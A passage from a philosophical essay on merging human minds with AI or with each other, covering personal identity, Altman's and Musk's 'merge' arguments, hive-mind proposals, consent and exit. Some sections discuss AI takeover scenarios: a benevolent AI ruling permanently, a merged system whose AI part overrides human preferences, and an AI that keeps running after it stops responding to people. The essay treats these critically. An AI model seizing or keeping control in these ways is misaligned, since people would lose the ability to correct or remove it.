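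In the Mind Matters conversation, the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor raises the twins as a natural experiment on Koch's proposal, but they don't refute it. They have two intact cortices and a limited bridge, so the pair may well have less Φ than either twin, in which case the theory predicts two subjects. Their family's reports fit that prediction, but they also fit almost every other theory.

### What it takes to be the same person

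Even if someone is conscious after a merger, it might be someone else, because being exactly like a person is not the same as being that person. Chalmers imagines a twin identical to him down to the last molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

Philosophers disagree about what else survival requires. On bodily accounts, which Chalmers calls biological, a person survives as long as the living organism does or, in some versions, as long as the brain does. On psychological accounts, a person survives if the right kind of continuity connects their memories, intentions and character to those of a later person. On closest-continuer accounts, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided that it is close enough.

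Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection to a future person, which he called relation R, rather than identity. Unlike identity, relation R can hold to different degrees and can connect one person to two future people.

| Account | Gradual replacement of the brain | Copying a living person | Fusing two linked people |
|---|---|---|---|
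| Bodily | The person dies once too little living brain is left | The original survives and the copy is someone new | Both survive while their bodies and brains live, even with one mind |
| Psychological | The person survives, if the result is conscious | Both have a claim, but they can't both be the original | Both people have a claim to be the result, but they can't both be right |
| Closest continuer | The person survives, because there is no rival | The original survives | Unclear, because the two people's claims tie |
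| Parfit's | What matters continues | What matters continues in both | What matters continues partly, depending on how much of each person remains |

Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. In a larger 2020 survey, roughly 54% of respondents considered replacing a brain with a digital emulation to be death, and about 28% considered it survival.

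### Replacing a brain slowly

Chalmers imagines technicians replacing the brain of a man called Dave with silicon circuits, 1% each month. Each circuit does exactly what the neurons it replaced did, so Dave behaves normally throughout. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left.

Chalmers first argues that Dave would probably stay fully conscious, because he finds the two alternatives hard to believe. If Dave's consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component, perhaps a single neuron, would make the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, Dave would at some stage have only half his former experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed.

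According to integrated information theory, by contrast, Dave's consciousness would fade if a conventional computer took over the neurons' work, though he would keep saying that he felt fine. This is less absurd than it sounds, since some people who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see. But those patients make obvious mistakes, such as walking into furniture, and Dave would make none. Under the same theory, he might stay conscious if the replacement circuits sat where the neurons had been and had the same physical connections. Chalmers treats the two methods as much the same, but if the theory is right, Dave's consciousness could depend on which one the technicians chose.

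Chalmers's argument about identity also uses small steps. After one month, with 1% of his brain replaced, Dave is surely still Dave. If replacing another 1% never turns him into someone else, he is still Dave after 100 months. A critic could say that Dave survives to a smaller and smaller degree, but Chalmers replies that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, and few people think that this is slowly killing them. He adds that if Dave stays conscious throughout, an unbroken stream of consciousness connects the original Dave to the final one. Chalmers is fairly confident that this would be survival, and would choose it over life in an increasingly slow biological body.

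The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are more pessimistic in *The Metaphysics of Uploading* (2012), where they treat a person as a particular thing rather than a pattern of information. Ordinary things move along a continuous path, but in an upload only information about the brain travels to the computer, and the same information could go to several computers at once. If sending all of it together doesn't move a person, it isn't obvious why sending it in small pieces would.

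The objection is strong when a computer in another city takes over the work of Dave's neurons by radio. It is weaker when each circuit replaces a neuron inside his skull, because nothing then has to jump from one place to another. Similarly, a ship can remain the same ship while its crew replaces planks at sea, but a replica built from its plans is a different ship.

### Making a copy

Suppose instead that a scanner leaves Dave's brain unharmed and also creates a digital Dave. Chalmers calls them BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends, because BioDave is Dave. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it seems odd that destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

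Closest-continuer theorists accept the odd result that DigiDave counts as Dave once BioDave is gone, because he then has no rival. Dave's survival would then depend on what happened to somebody else, much as consciousness depends on a comparison under the exclusion rule. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is Parfit's view that neither BioDave nor DigiDave is strictly identical to Dave, but that Dave survives in both in the way that matters. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would still hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain.

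A system could absorb a copy of someone without affecting the original person. If uploads are conscious, the copy would be a separate conscious being, and what happened to it inside the system could harm it even though the original survived.

### When two people become one

Fusion raises a difficulty that Dave's case does not. Suppose engineers link Ana and Ben a little more each month until they have one mind. By the reasoning about small steps, no single month's connections could turn Ana into someone else, so the final mind is Ana. By the same reasoning, it is also Ben. But then Ana and Ben are the same person, even though they started as two different people.

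The reasoning must fail somewhere. Perhaps one of them stops existing at some step, or both do, or at some stage there is no definite answer about whether they have survived. Chalmers could reply that Dave's case is safer, because nobody else could claim to be the resulting person and each circuit preserves exactly what the neurons did, whereas fusion has to change how both brains work. Still, the contradiction shows that merging slowly isn't enough to guarantee everyone's survival.

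Bodily accounts avoid the contradiction because there are still two living bodies, and therefore two people. But Ana and Ben would survive only in a limited sense if they shared every thought and feeling. If the merger also dissolved their bodies, as in *The End of Evangelion*, they would not survive even in this sense.

Parfit imagined fusing with someone whose tastes and politics differed from his. In his account, compatible preferences could coexist, so if each person loved a different painter, the fused person could enjoy both. Opposed preferences would weaken each other or cancel out, so a loyal Labour voter and a loyal Conservative might become a floating voter. How much of each person survived would depend on how alike they had been.

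Whether a person survived would also depend on how many people joined. If everyone had equal influence on the merged mind's aims, Ana would have half the influence in a merger of two, a tenth in a merger of ten, and about one part in eight billion in a merger of everyone alive. Her memories might all survive, since a large enough mind could store everyone's, but her wishes would hardly affect what it did.

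Parfit called two stages of a life strongly connected if they had at least half as many direct links, such as memories and intentions, as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. In a slow enough merger, each day's mind could be strongly connected to the previous day's, forming an unbroken chain from Ana to the final mind. But few of her intentions or character traits might last to the end of the chain, and Parfit cared about these direct links as well as the chain. Ageing also weakens direct links, and an old woman may have little in common with the child she was. Her aims, however, grew out of her own life, while nearly all of the merged mind's aims would have come from other people.

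## Should people want to merge with AI?

Even someone who expected to survive a merger would need a reason to want one. Some supporters think merging with AI may be the only safe way to live alongside it. Others think a merged life could be better than a separate one, whether or not AI is dangerous.

### Joining AI to survive it

Sam Altman made the best-known safety argument for merging in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*. He reasoned that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He expected superhuman AI to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first, so he thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". In his view, people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and loads its main software,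 after which it is no longer needed.

Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes an August 2014 tweet in which Elon Musk hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader". He later warned that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people in the position of house cats, and he presented Neuralink's implants as a way to keep up.

Altman's very broad idea of a merge included electrodes in the brain, but also everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", which Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* says doesn't sound like a true merge. Altman thought the merge had already started, because phones directed what people did and search engines determined what they thought. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do. He was describing the beginning of absorption through dependence, so by his own account some kinds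 of merge are worth avoiding.

### What Altman and Musk said in 2026

On 1 May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, contrasts this with a 2016 interview in which Altman said he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud. Altman told *The New York Times* in November that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (EconoTimes, 2026).

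On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and "as human capabilities grow". The proposal is compatible with his 2017 wish for people to join AI before it overtook them, since enhanced people would justify a higher limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

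Musk has moved in almost the opposite direction. Early in 2026 he said that humans "are just the 'biological bootloader'" for digital superintelligence (The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026)). He told *The Economist* that people would lose meaningful control within about ten years, because he found it hard to imagine a chimpanzee being in charge of humans (Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*). By October he was presenting the bootloader role as a possible success, saying that taking superintelligence to other stars would be "a great success condition" for a bootloader (quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026)).

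*Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Musk still warns about the dangers of AI. But his new definition of success gives people no reason to merge with it, because a bootloader has done its job once the main system starts, even if it never runs again. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is a critic's reading of one interview, though the October remark fits it.

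### Would joining remove the conflict?

Suppose a merged system has to decide what to do with some land. Its human part values a park there at 10, and its AI part values a data centre there at 6. If w is the human part's share of influence over the whole, the system builds the park only when

10w > 6(1 − w)

The park wins only if w, the human part's share of influence, is above 0.375. If that share is a tenth, the data centre wins by 5.4 to 1, even though the park matters more to people than the data centre does to the AI. The system then has no internal conflict because the human part's preference has been overridden. Joining therefore protects people only if they keep enough influence over the whole, and Altman doesn't explain in his argument how they would.

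Musk describes the cortex as doing much of its thinking for the limbic system, a group of older brain regions that helps produce emotions and drives, and he imagines AI as a third layer that serves both. A small part can direct a much larger one, as when hunger sends someone to look up recipes. But the cortex and the limbic system grew in one body and depend on each other to survive, while an AI could keep running after it stopped responding to its human part.

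Merging with an AI would be safe only if engineers could build one that reliably gives weight to what people want. But people could also live safely beside such an AI without merging with it. Connecting people's brains to an AI that lacked this concern for what they want would give it access to those brains.

Supporters of merging could reply that people should build AI only as an extension of themselves, so that no second species exists. That would remove the conflict, but companies are already building independent systems, and brain implants transmit far too little information to compete with them.

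Altman's argument also creates a new conflict, because people who merged and people who didn't would both want the same planet. By his reasoning, they would fight unless everyone merged. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* questions the assumption that the merge is inevitable and universal. Altman also wanted "one team" whose members care about each other, but people can form such a team without sharing a mind.

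A better version of the safety argument is about keeping control. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* expresses doubt that people can keep their "collective grasp on the world" without new technology, including a faster fusion of people and machines. If an implant helped people follow an AI's reasoning, they could supervise it better. But the implant would have to improve their judgement. One that only let them approve the AI's suggestions faster would make supervision worse.

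### Is individualism only the current fashion?

Danaher and Petersen argue that merging minds could be good in itself. They mean merging with other people's minds, as Danaher explained when he announced their paper in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society (New Paper)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020), so their arguments may not all apply to merging with AI.

Danaher and Petersen first argue that because moral views have changed so much, people should accept that their present views could be wrong, including the view that individuals matter most. A white man in Europe in the late 1700s, for example, would probably have approved of slavery and thought that women should have fewer rights. Danaher and Petersen add that the belief that individuals matter most is fairly recent and mostly Western. Ancient Greek societies put the family and the state first, and many Buddhists deny that there is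 a self at all.

One objection is that people who are open to every moral view cannot judge any of them. Danaher and Petersen reply that we can judge new ways of life by goods that most traditions already value. The philosopher Tim Christie objects that a Borg-like society would differ so much from ours that we can't properly assess it. Danaher and Petersen answer that unity comes in degrees, so people could approach such a society gradually and assess each stage.

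The argument is a good reason to listen to defenders of the hive mind, but it can't show that they are right. Its examples may even count against their view, since the abolition of slavery and the spread of women's rights both gave more individuals standing of their own against groups that had used them. If past moral progress is a guide, it favours taking individuals more seriously.

### Four things a hive mind might offer

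Danaher and Petersen think that a hive mind could give people more intimacy, achievement, impartiality and meaning.

Friends and lovers try to know each other fully, but the barrier between their minds always prevents it. Sharing each other's experiences could remove that barrier. One objection is that intimacy needs two people. Danaher and Petersen reply that members of a looser hive mind could keep some individuality, and that nothing in the idea of intimacy tells us to stop before the boundary disappears. But intimacy could grow as the boundary weakens and still depend on having one. Conversation gets better as two people understand each other, yet if each already knew everything the other would say, they would have nothing to talk about. Merging with an AI has a further problem, because an AI without experiences would have none to share with the person.

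The argument from achievement starts from the fact that people solve hard problems together. Modern science needs large teams, and sometimes no single author understands the whole paper. Someone might object that achievements matter only when individuals achieve them. Danaher and Petersen reply that a cure for cancer matters far more than who finds it. They are right about cancer, but their point weakens the case for merging. If a separate AI can find the cure, patients will benefit without merging. People would need to merge only if they wanted to take part in the discovery.

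Danaher and Petersen's argument about impartiality follows Derek Parfit, who felt less imprisoned in himself once he stopped believing in a deep, separate self. If people saw themselves as parts of one mind, they might give up greed and favouritism. Danaher and Petersen accept the objection that individualism also supports virtues such as courage, charity and a sense of responsibility, and claim only that there are other good ways to live. Yet a mind that looks after its own parts is serving itself, not being generous. A hive mind of a million people could also be as selfish towards outsiders as any nation.

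In response to the worry that meaning requires an individual self, Danaher and Petersen argue that a collective could enjoy things, discover truths and create beauty. They also draw on the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that people find meaning by going beyond their limits and becoming part of something larger. This idea may appeal to people who already find meaning in a religion or a cause. Their suggestion that joining could offer a longer life is less convincing, because a collective can outlive its members without extending their lives.

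### Three objections and their replies

Danaher and Petersen consider the objection that people can't simply abandon individualism. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that each body needs one plan of action, because one pair of legs can't walk in two directions. She concludes that the drives in that body have to form a single agent. Christie adds that humans are separate organisms and don't live like bees in a hive.

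Danaher and Petersen reply in four ways:

- Human culture already resembles a hive, because people build things that none of them fully understands.
- Some people, including the philosopher Galen Strawson, say they have no strong sense of a lasting self.
- Korsgaard and Christie both accept that technology could change the facts they rely on.
- A hive mind might itself be a large individual, in which case the values of individualism would simply move up to it.

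The point about technology is the best of these. Strawson feels little connection to his past and future selves, but he doesn't claim to share anyone else's experience, so his testimony isn't about merging with others. The values of individualism might also lose their purpose if they applied to the merged whole rather than its members. A country can win its independence and still be a dictatorship whose citizens aren't free.

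Their second objection is that communist and nationalist regimes put the group above the individual, and millions of people suffered. Danaher and Petersen answer that these regimes were not trying to create a group mind, used force, and lacked the technology to unite people properly. All of this is true, but the regimes also had leaders who claimed to know what the people really wanted. A hive mind that included an AI would need a process for deciding what the whole wanted, and whoever controlled that process could make the same claim with less chance of being contradicted.

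The third objection is that nobody could meaningfully consent to join. It needs a fuller answer, partly because people might never face a single moment of choice.

### How good steps can lead to a bad end

Danaher and Petersen describe a gradual path. An implant might first let someone send a silent message to their husband from a party. Later a grandmother could watch a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, and eventually people could share emotions. They argue that people could justify each step by values they already hold, even if the last one leaves them in a radically different situation.

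The philosopher Warren Quinn showed in 1990 how a series of choices that each seem reasonable can end badly. He imagined a man wearing a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week the man can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back. The increase in pain at each setting is too small to notice, so moving up always seems worthwhile. At the top he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would gladly return all the money to be at 0 again.

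The loss of independence could build up in the same way. If each new convenience left someone with 95% of the control they had before, they would hardly notice any single change, but after 50 they would have about 8% of their original control. Unlike Quinn's man, they might not regret it, because each step could also change what they cared about. Their approval at the end would then be weak evidence that the change was good for them.

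A whole society can go wrong this way too. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture giving the speaker's personal views, warns that wise decisions at every step can still produce an outcome people don't want. Each company that hands its management to AI may be acting sensibly, while people as a whole lose control of the economy.

Small steps don't always lead somewhere bad. People learned to read by small steps and are better off for it. But anyone considering a step should compare where it would leave them with where they started, as well as with where they were yesterday, and should listen to people who stopped earlier.

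### Who bears the harm, and who is responsible?

Christie's work on the separateness of people raises a problem that Danaher and Petersen don't solve. Someone can reasonably put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the same person gets the benefit, but it is usually wrong to make one person suffer to spare someone else a greater pain. A hive mind might treat its members' suffering like the hour at the dentist, as acceptable if gains elsewhere in the whole make up for it.

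That might be fair if the members shared all their experiences. But rational unity is much easier to achieve than experiential unity. A group could make decisions as one while each member still suffered alone, and the comparison with the dentist would then be a dangerous mistake.

Responsibility is also hard to assign in linked minds. David Lyreskog and colleagues argued in *Merging Minds* (2023) that existing accounts of collective agency don't properly describe people whose brains are connected by technology. Suppose software combines signals from ten linked soldiers and fires a weapon when their total passes a threshold. Perhaps six leaned towards firing and four against, but none decided to fire. Punishing all ten would be unfair to the four, while blaming only the software's designers would treat the soldiers as sensors. Members of an ordinary committee can at least vote against a decision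 and have their votes recorded.

### Extinction, ownership and self-determination

Torres argues that a merger might amount to human extinction. Uploaded people would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories and personality traits so easily that they would meld into one hive mind. Torres would classify them as a new species of "digital posthumans".

If everyone chose to upload and survived it, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but each person's life would have continued. They would lose a way of life, with its births, meals and old age, and people can reasonably mourn that. Being able to share memories also doesn't mean that people would share all of them, just as very few people with phones broadcast their whole day, although most could.

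Torres's question about who would own the computers is harder to answer. An uploaded person might live on hardware that somebody else owned. Like a landlord, the owner could raise the rent, but they could also slow the person down, copy them, edit their memories or switch the machine off. Before uploading, people would need legal rights that survived a change of owner or the owner's bankruptcy.

Torres also expects rich technologists to keep everyone else from merging. This is a guess, and companies often make more money by selling a technology widely. It also conflicts with the charge that merging would mean extinction, because people are better off being excluded from a disaster. Both worries could still be right if the people left out had to live under those who had merged.

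Ruxandra Teslo is concerned with who decides humanity's future. An employee of a large AI company told her that he expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He said this wasn't his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco regard this "handover" as one of the better possibilities. In her reading, the blogger Scott Alexander would prefer to let a fully trustworthy, godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's.

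Teslo replies that comfortable people would then live in a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide", and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean there. Although one voter among millions hardly affects a country's direction now, as a defender of handover might point out, voters can remove a government together, and the next one will come from among them. They couldn't do that to an AI that had taken permanent control.

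A merger would keep people inside the system that decides, but it would avoid this problem only if the human part had real influence. Teslo's criticism therefore applies just as much to a merger in which the AI part makes the decisions. Altman himself has warned of people ceding control, intentionally or by accident, when "we can't get it back" (TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*).

### Can someone agree to stop being separate?

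An agreement to sell oneself into slavery seems invalid, but Danaher and Petersen argue that joining a hive mind is different because a slave remains an individual. If joining left someone with enough individuality to object, that person should be free to withdraw. If joining dissolved the individual, it would be more like voluntary euthanasia. Anyone who thinks people can rationally agree to die for a good enough reason should accept that they can agree to merge.

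This is partly persuasive, but the two choices differ in what people can know. Someone who asks for euthanasia usually knows the suffering they want to end, while someone who merges gives up a familiar life for one that nobody can describe to them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul compares such choices to an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have already accepted all recommend it, but they now have a vampire's tastes. People who had merged might be just as enthusiastic, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the merger had made them happy or had changed what they would complain about.

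Consent might also protect people poorly later on. Danaher and Petersen suggest that it might no longer matter in a fully joined society, though people should still respect it at intermediate stages, if only as a legacy of the old morality. But the collective would become most able to ignore its members just as their consent stopped counting, and it might be the one to judge when that had happened. Parents could also connect their children before they were old enough to refuse.

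### What would refusing cost?

A free choice requires a tolerable alternative. If employers preferred merged workers, someone who refused might keep a separate mind but lose their income.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model in 1978 that shows how far such pressure can spread. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, the first will merge whatever anyone else does. The second will merge once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. The first person's decision sets off the second's, which sets off the third's, until all 100 have merged. Yet 99 of them would have stayed separate if nobody else had merged. Universal acceptance would therefore be poor evidence that people wanted to merge.

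In the same model, a small protection could help: if the second person waited for two others to merge instead of one, the process would stop after a single merger. Laws could help people resist pressure by banning employers from requiring implants, or by guaranteeing that schools, banks and hospitals serve people without them. Such laws would be much easier to pass while most voters were still unmerged.

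### Could people leave?

Danaher and Petersen recommend that people try moderate forms of joining before doing anything irreversible. How easily someone could leave would depend on how they joined.

| Form of joining | What leaving would involve | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on an AI assistant | Using another source of advice, or none | Lost skills, or work that requires the assistant |
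| An implant that reads the brain | Switching it off, or surgery | Losing an ability such as speech |
| An artificial extension of the cortex, after years of use | Disconnecting part of the person's memory and thinking | The remaining brain may not manage alone |
| Uploading that destroys the brain | Moving to another computer or a new body | The owner may refuse, and the old brain is gone |
| Complete fusion with other minds | Dividing one mind into several | Nobody separate is left to ask for it |

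An off switch might not be enough to protect someone who merges with an AI, because the merger could remove their desire to use it. It would be safer for the connection to end regularly by default. After some time disconnected, the person could decide whether to reconnect.

Having people leave the merged system for a while before deciding whether to return would also have problems. A person who had just lost half their memory and all their company might beg to return for the same reason that a smoker wants a cigarette. In Star Trek: Voyager, Seven of Nine at first demands to go back to the Borg. The time apart would have to be long enough for the distress to fade. If a merger went so deep that nobody could safely spend that long alone, they could no longer leave, and people should know this before they join.

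### What separate minds are good for

Separate minds make different mistakes, which makes them useful even to people who place no special value on individuality. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the advantage in 1785. If each person judges a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority in a group of 11 will be right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%. If all 101 people repeat one shared judgement, they will be right only 60% of the time.

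If they share one judgement on half of the questions and think independently about the rest, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. They could come to share judgements by all asking the same AI, even without joining their brains.

A merged mind might judge better than any of its members, because it could combine everything they knew. But even if it were right 99% of the time, there would be no separate person to notice when it was wrong. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, who reviewed new drugs for the US government, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. It was already on sale in dozens of countries, and it turned out to cause severe birth defects. Her refusal protected people because she judged the drug separately from the officials who had allowed it elsewhere.

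A defender of the hive mind could argue that a joined mind could have doubts, just as one person can. Its designers might keep some parts independent to check the rest. Those parts would need their own information, their own reasoning and the power to stop the whole. They would then be separate minds again in the ways that matter for catching errors, and the result would resemble a good institution more than the Borg.

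The same reasoning limits Danaher and Petersen's argument for openness. If people should be willing to try new ways of living because present values may be wrong, they need to be able to compare the results. A few willing groups could try sharing their minds while everyone else watched. If all of humanity joined at once, nobody outside would be left to judge whether the experiment had failed.
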